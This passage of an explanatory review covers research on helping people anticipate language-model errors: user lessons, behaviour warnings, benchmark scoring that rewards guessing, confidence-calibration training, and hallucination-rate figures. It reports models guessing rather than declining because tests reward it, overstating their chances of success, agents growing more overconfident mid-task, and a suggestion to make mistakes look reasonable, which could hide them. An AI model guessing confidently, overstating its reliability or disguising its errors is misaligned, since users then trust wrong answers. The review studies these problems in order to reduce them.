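| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Questions that no lesson covered | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
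| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Participants seem to have applied a lesson that GPT-3.5 does well on sociology to questions about moral scenarios, which no lesson mentioned. They expected the model to fail on 16 of these questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards. They seem to have made the opposite mistake on machine learning, where they applied a lesson about failures in quantitative calculation to questions the model could answer. Even an accurate lesson can therefore make users' predictions worse if they apply it to the wrong questions.

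Most of the overall improvement could have come from participants learning when to answer "uncertain". That was apparently the right response to the five of the 20 questions that matched no lesson, but participants had no way of knowing this before the lessons. If all 20 questions counted equally, the rise from 0 to 0.63 on those five would by itself raise the average score by about 16 percentage points (5/20 × 63). The total average improvement was 11 points for participants with a graduate-level background in computer science and 20 points for the others.

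The study also had no control group that repeated the questions without lessons. People may do better on questions they have already seen because they have had longer to think, so it is unclear how much of any improvement came from the lessons. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, recruited through the researchers' own network. The researchers had first tried online workers, but trusted only two of six to have understood the task. Acquaintances could ask what the instructions meant, but they may also have tried harder than ordinary users would.

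The experiment provides some evidence that people can use a written description of a model's failures soon after reading it, at least when the description names the subject at hand. It doesn't show that they would make fewer mistakes in their own work.

### Putting the warning beside the answer

If the software decides which cases a lesson covers, users can't apply the lesson to the wrong case. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested "behaviour descriptions", short statements of how an AI performs on a particular kind of case. Their 225 participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some had help from a simulated AI, and some had that help plus a warning whenever a case belonged to a group on which the AI did badly.

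Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases but only three of the ten from its two weak groups. For hotel reviews, the weak groups were very short reviews and reviews with more than three exclamation marks, both of which software can easily detect.

People who saw the warnings were more accurate than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points on reviews and 8 on birds. They were not significantly more accurate on satellite images, which people already classified correctly about 90% of the time. But the proper test of the warnings is to compare people who saw them with people who used the same AI without them, and the overall difference between those groups was not statistically significant in any of the three tasks.

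The warnings helped most with woodpeckers. The AI often confused two species, and people who saw its answers without a warning did worse than people who had no AI. People who saw the warning did about as well as those who had no AI, because they could tell the birds apart once they looked for themselves.

With the reviews, though, people had little idea which ones were fake. There were only two possible answers, so a participant warned that the AI was right on 20% of a certain type of review could have been right on 80% of them by always choosing the opposite answer. Yet people who saw the warnings did no better on these reviews than people who did not. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A warning that told them to choose the other answer might have been more useful.

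Cabrera and colleagues report that people who had seen warnings about the AI's weak cases also followed it more on ordinary cases, perhaps because its failures then seemed confined to a few known types. This difference was not statistically significant either. If the effect is real, it helps when the warnings cover nearly all of an AI's errors, as they did here, but it would be dangerous if they covered only a third.

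### Teaching what a model is

A broader lesson about how language models work or what they are would take less research and might apply to more than one model, but the evidence that such lessons make people more careful is weak.

In an experiment by Rismani and colleagues, 48 people wrote a job application letter with a writing assistant based on GPT-3.5. Half first watched a four-minute video on how to use it. The others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the language model produced its suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions. People who watched the longer video accepted more faulty suggestions relative to the length of their letters, and their finished letters contained more errors, with a moderate effect size of 0.67. They also found the assistant somewhat easier to use.

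Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the system made people too confident in it, which is plausible, but the result is fragile. In a pilot with eight people, those who had seen the longer video accepted faulty suggestions about half as often as the others, the reverse of the main finding. Neither video taught people where the assistant failed, and there was no pattern to learn because the program spoiled suggestions at random. The two groups' letters were also equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

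Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested three videos, each under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In November 2024, 470 people watched one video or none, then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as holding beliefs or remembering things. People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.8 out of 7, compared with 2.4 for the other groups. A second experiment nine months later, with 604 new participants, found a similar effect.

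The second experiment also tested whether the videos changed how people used a chatbot's answers. It used the same invented AI, Theta, and the same kind of difficult factual questions as Kim and colleagues' experiment on explanations and sources. People gave the same answer as Theta 74% to 77% of the time, whichever video they had seen. Seeing a chatbot as a companion changed what people believed about its mind but had no detectable effect on how often they followed its answers.

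The machine video did make people more cautious about answers that contradicted themselves. Those who watched it followed 57% of these answers, compared with 62% across all the groups. This fits the earlier finding that fewer people handed all their work to an AI called "the black box" than to one with a human name. But Chen and colleagues had made half of the contradictory answers correct, so a contradiction was not a sign of an error, unlike in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

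### How long a lesson lasts

All of these experiments tested people during the lesson or soon after it. The companion video worked again nine months later, but on different people, so that result isn't evidence that anyone remembered the message.

Users would need new lessons when the model changed, even if they remembered the old ones perfectly. On the MathCAMPS problems, five standards were above the teaching threshold for GPT-3.5, but only one was for GPT-4o. If a user had memorised the five lessons for GPT-3.5 and then switched to GPT-4o, at least four would no longer have met the threshold. GPT-4o's single standard accounted for only 11.2% of its errors, so even a correct, up-to-date lesson would not have covered the rest.

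Part of that decline comes from using a fixed threshold. Suppose a newer model gets 20 of 1,000 questions wrong, and ten of those errors are in a group of 60 questions. The group's coverage is 0.5, but its error ratio is only 10/50 = 0.2, so it would fail the test. A user who avoided the model on those questions would lose 50 right answers. She could instead find half of the model's errors by checking just those 60 answers, 6% of the total. Stringham and colleagues accept that lower thresholds may suit very accurate models and high-stakes fields such as medicine. For such models, a lesson could teach people which answers to check instead of which questions to avoid.

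The lessons for GPT-3.5 covered its strengths and weaknesses, so once they are out of date, they could lead users to trust a new model too much or too little.

Cabrera and colleagues propose that developers release new behaviour descriptions with each new model. Software can replace the description shown beside an answer at once, but somebody would first have to test the new version and find its patterns, and the automatic methods for doing so are still unreliable. People also have to unlearn what they know, and retraining them is slow. Stringham and colleagues' sessions took up to 75 minutes, including both tests, which is a lot to repeat every few months for each model a person uses.

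Some habits, such as opening the sources or clicking a button to check the evidence, work with any chatbot and remain useful after an update. But they take time on right answers as well as wrong ones, whereas a user with an accurate list of failure patterns would know which answers she didn't need to check.

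## Training models to show when they may be wrong

A model could help users sort its reliable answers from its unreliable ones. If it declined questions it was likely to get wrong, or gave a confidence that matched its chance of being right, users wouldn't have to memorise where it fails. They could also keep heeding its warnings after an update, as long as the developer trained the new version to give equally good ones.

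### Why tests reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make up answers partly because developers compete on tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing instead of answering "I don't know".

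Suppose two models can each correctly answer 70 out of 100 questions and have a one in five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one declines to answer the remaining 30, it scores 70. If the other guesses, it scores about 76 and ranks higher, even though it gives about 24 wrong answers.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a graded scale, on which "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer containing invented facts. Asking a model not to guess doesn't always help. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

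They propose subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. "I don't know" still scores zero. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, answering pays only when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% likely to be right would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), while one that is 95% likely to be right would gain half a point. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, and the guessing model's score in the example above falls from 76 to 52, well below the honest model's.

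A model given the confidence threshold can answer more freely when the penalty for mistakes is small and more cautiously when it is large, but a model that isn't told the penalty has to compromise between the two. Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks to include these penalties, because a separate honesty test would do little good if a cautious model scored lower on all the others.

Their paper argues for this scoring but doesn't train a model with it. The scoring would also miss cases where a chatbot answers when it should have asked what the user wanted, which was the most common fault in the logged ChatGPT conversations. For example, if someone asks about phones and means landlines, a grader could mark an answer about mobile phones as correct.

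Scoring is probably not the only cause. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists it alongside two other explanations. One is a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. The other is that developers train models on human ratings, and raters prefer answers that agree with them. But a model can be useful without always being right if it gives some sign of which answers are doubtful, and there is evidence that models' internal probabilities contain that information.

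### Paying for accurate confidence

A stated probability is more flexible than "I don't know", because each reader can decide how much confidence is enough. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give one with every answer. Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding right answers and nothing else. Damani and colleagues subtracted a penalty for misjudged confidence:

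reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *q* is the model's stated confidence. The table covers the case where an answer has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

In general, the average reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is the true chance of being right and *q* is the chance the model states. The second term is zero when the model states exactly *p*. The remaining term, *p*², grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

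The second property is easy to lose. If the reward covered only confidence, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence in it. Some penalties still favor this trick when the model also gets a point for a correct answer. With a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, an answer that has a 60% chance of being right and is stated with 60% confidence would score about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would score zero.

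The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from different paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science.

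| Questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like those in training | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Like those in training | Right answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets | Right answers only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets | Right answers and confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence was no better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. Training with the new reward made that confidence informative with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before answering, without retraining it, its calibration error on the familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

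The calibration error of 0.21 on the six other sets is still large. The model sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question on different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%. Its confidences were least reliable on unfamiliar questions, where a user would most want to rely on them.

### Asking a model whether it can do the job

A model's confidence in a finished answer helps a user decide whether to check it, but to decide whether to give the model a task, she needs a forecast of whether it will succeed. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families to estimate their probability of success on each of 1,140 Python tasks, then had them attempt the tasks.

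Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete, so the difference between a 90% forecast for one task and a 60% forecast for another is somewhat informative. Newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting this, though overconfidence fell steadily across the Claude models.

In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row. It earned a dollar for each success, lost a dollar for each failure, and could turn down any offer. The researchers chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. Accepting every offer would therefore earn nothing on average, while a model that perfectly predicted which tasks it could do would average 50 cents per offer.

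GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every job and made roughly no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. It had mainly become more selective, and its forecasts were hardly better than before at separating good jobs from bad ones. All the models made fairly sensible decisions given their own forecasts, so the losses came from overly optimistic forecasts.

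Agents don't reliably judge their chances better once they have seen the problem. In the third experiment, ten models repaired real software, using up to 70 actions per task, and gave a new forecast after each action. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, and it was the weakest model in the test. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others. A user who asks an agent halfway through whether the job is going well is therefore likely to get an overly optimistic answer.

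Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in the first two experiments because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its forecast. The newest models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also about a year old. An overconfident AI can still be useful, since people given immediate feedback have learned to discount its confidence. But they can do that only if the AI is less confident when it is going to fail.

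### How often leading models guess

The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health, business and software. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate" in autumn 2026, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

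The name is a little misleading, because the rate isn't the share of all answers that are wrong:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This rate is the share of questions a model gets wrong, rather than declines, out of all those it doesn't answer correctly. A model that got 95 questions right, got four wrong and declined one would have a rate of 80%, even though its users would rarely see an error.

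Readers therefore need to see the rate alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at the time, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. The table shows what these figures imply for 100 questions, with rounding.

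| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Share wrong, leaving out the last group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7% |

Fable 5.1's implied hallucination rate was about 69%. Fable scores higher than Carbon under the right-or-wrong scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Carbon scores higher with a one-point penalty for each mistake, and would lead by far more with a nine-point penalty. A user who can easily check answers may still prefer Fable because it gives nine more right answers, but Carbon is safer for a user who can't check.

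Some rankings have begun to give credit for not guessing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on these questions 10% of the weight in the firm's main index and avoiding wrong guesses another 5%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but the incentive is weak. Carbon's lead of 48 percentage points over GPT-6.2 Astra in avoiding wrong guesses adds only 2.4 points on the index, and GPT-6.2 Astra still ranks higher.

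Guessing has become less common in some product lines. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test on which all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points from Gemini 3 Pro to its successor. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for the model before it. Accuracy also rose slightly, so the newer model can't have improved just by refusing more questions. These older results can't be compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%, because Artificial Analysis has since removed the questions that had become too easy.

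### Whether people can use the signals

Damani and colleagues compared stated confidence with accuracy, Barkan and colleagues compared forecasts with results, and Artificial Analysis counted wrong guesses. None of them measured whether readers became better at predicting when the model would fail. Training models to signal doubt might help readers do this, since people judged answers better when the wording matched the model's confidence, but people can also overlook, misread or ignore a signal.

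An older method, *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), did include a test on people. It trained models with a simulated listener, which was a second model. The first model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The listener read each response with the answer itself blanked out and used the remaining text to decide whether to accept it. The researchers then trained the first model to favor right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, followed by right answers that it rejected, with wrong answers that it accepted ranked last.

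This training covers everything a reader might take as a sign of confidence, including tone and detail. When asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film had benefited from a Coolio song, the original model confidently named the wrong one. The trained model also got it wrong, but wrote that it thought the film was a Batman movie and wasn't too sure.

Five online workers then judged answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave before and after the training. The researchers left out questions the workers already knew the answer to.

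| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people accepted | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Other answers that people accepted | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

Before the training, people correctly decided whether to accept 41 of 79 answers, barely better than chance. Afterwards, they decided correctly on 54 of 78. They also accepted fewer wrong answers, a statistically significant drop. Some of that drop may have come from the model saying "I don't know" more often, which users need no skill to recognise but still benefit from.

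The experiment used only five people and one weak model, which is weak evidence for a general claim. The workers also treated each answer as if it came from a trivia teammate and could judge it only by how it was expressed, while real users can search the web or may already have an opinion. Still, the experiment measured the outcome that matters to users, and it would be simple to repeat with two versions of a current model, one with confidence training and one without.

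The training had drawbacks. Mistral-7B declined to answer about 25% of 1,000 trivia questions, up from fewer than 1%, though these were mostly questions it was less likely to get right. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, but its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90. It could also be rude when it was sure. It wrote "Pearl Harbor. Duh." to explain its answer, given with 100% confidence, that the attack on Pearl Harbor happened in December.

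This kind of training could also mislead people who use more than one chatbot. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues taught their model to add detail when it was right, so its readers had a reason to trust detailed answers. People tend to carry what they learn about one AI over to the next, and with most other chatbots, detail is not a reason to believe an answer.

### Making the errors easier to anticipate

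A warning that comes with the answer is too late to help someone decide whether to delegate the task, and models' forecasts of their own success are too optimistic to help either. Developers could instead try to train models to fail mainly where people already expect them to. They could give extra weight in training to questions that people find easy, or use a score that most heavily penalizes errors people were confident the model wouldn't make, like the one Vafa and colleagues used to compare models.

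A user who can anticipate an error before she sees the answer knows which answers to check. Raux suggested a different approach, making mistakes look reasonable to protect trust, but this could also hide them.

Making a model's errors predictable may reduce its ability somewhat, because working on the last few easy questions takes effort away from hard ones. Suppose a user gives a model 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, accepts the easy results and checks all the hard ones.

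| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks done correctly | 90 | 99 |
| Hard tasks done correctly | 70 | 50 |
| Total | 160 | 149 |
| Errors she misses | 10 | 1 |
| Tasks she has to redo | 30 | 50 |

Model A would score higher on a benchmark. Model B gives her nine fewer hidden errors but 20 more tasks to redo, so it is better for her if a hidden error is more than about 2.2 times as bad as having to redo a task.

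It is uncertain how much accuracy models lose when they are trained to show when they may be wrong. The best available evidence comes from training for confidence rather than for predictable errors. Damani and colleagues also trained models on mathematics. One version was first trained on 500 examples of how to analyse uncertainty, and its confidence was the best calibrated of all. But its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training. The researchers suspect that the examples made it forget some of what it had known. A version trained without them scored 50.9%, with less accurate confidence, so much of the loss may have come from the examples rather than from training the model to report its uncertainty.

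Developers have had little reason to accept even a slightly lower score, because a company that chose Model B would have to explain that decision to its customers. In the models from 2020 to 2023 that Zhou and colleagues tested, further training raised accuracy but made errors harder to predict from a question's difficulty.
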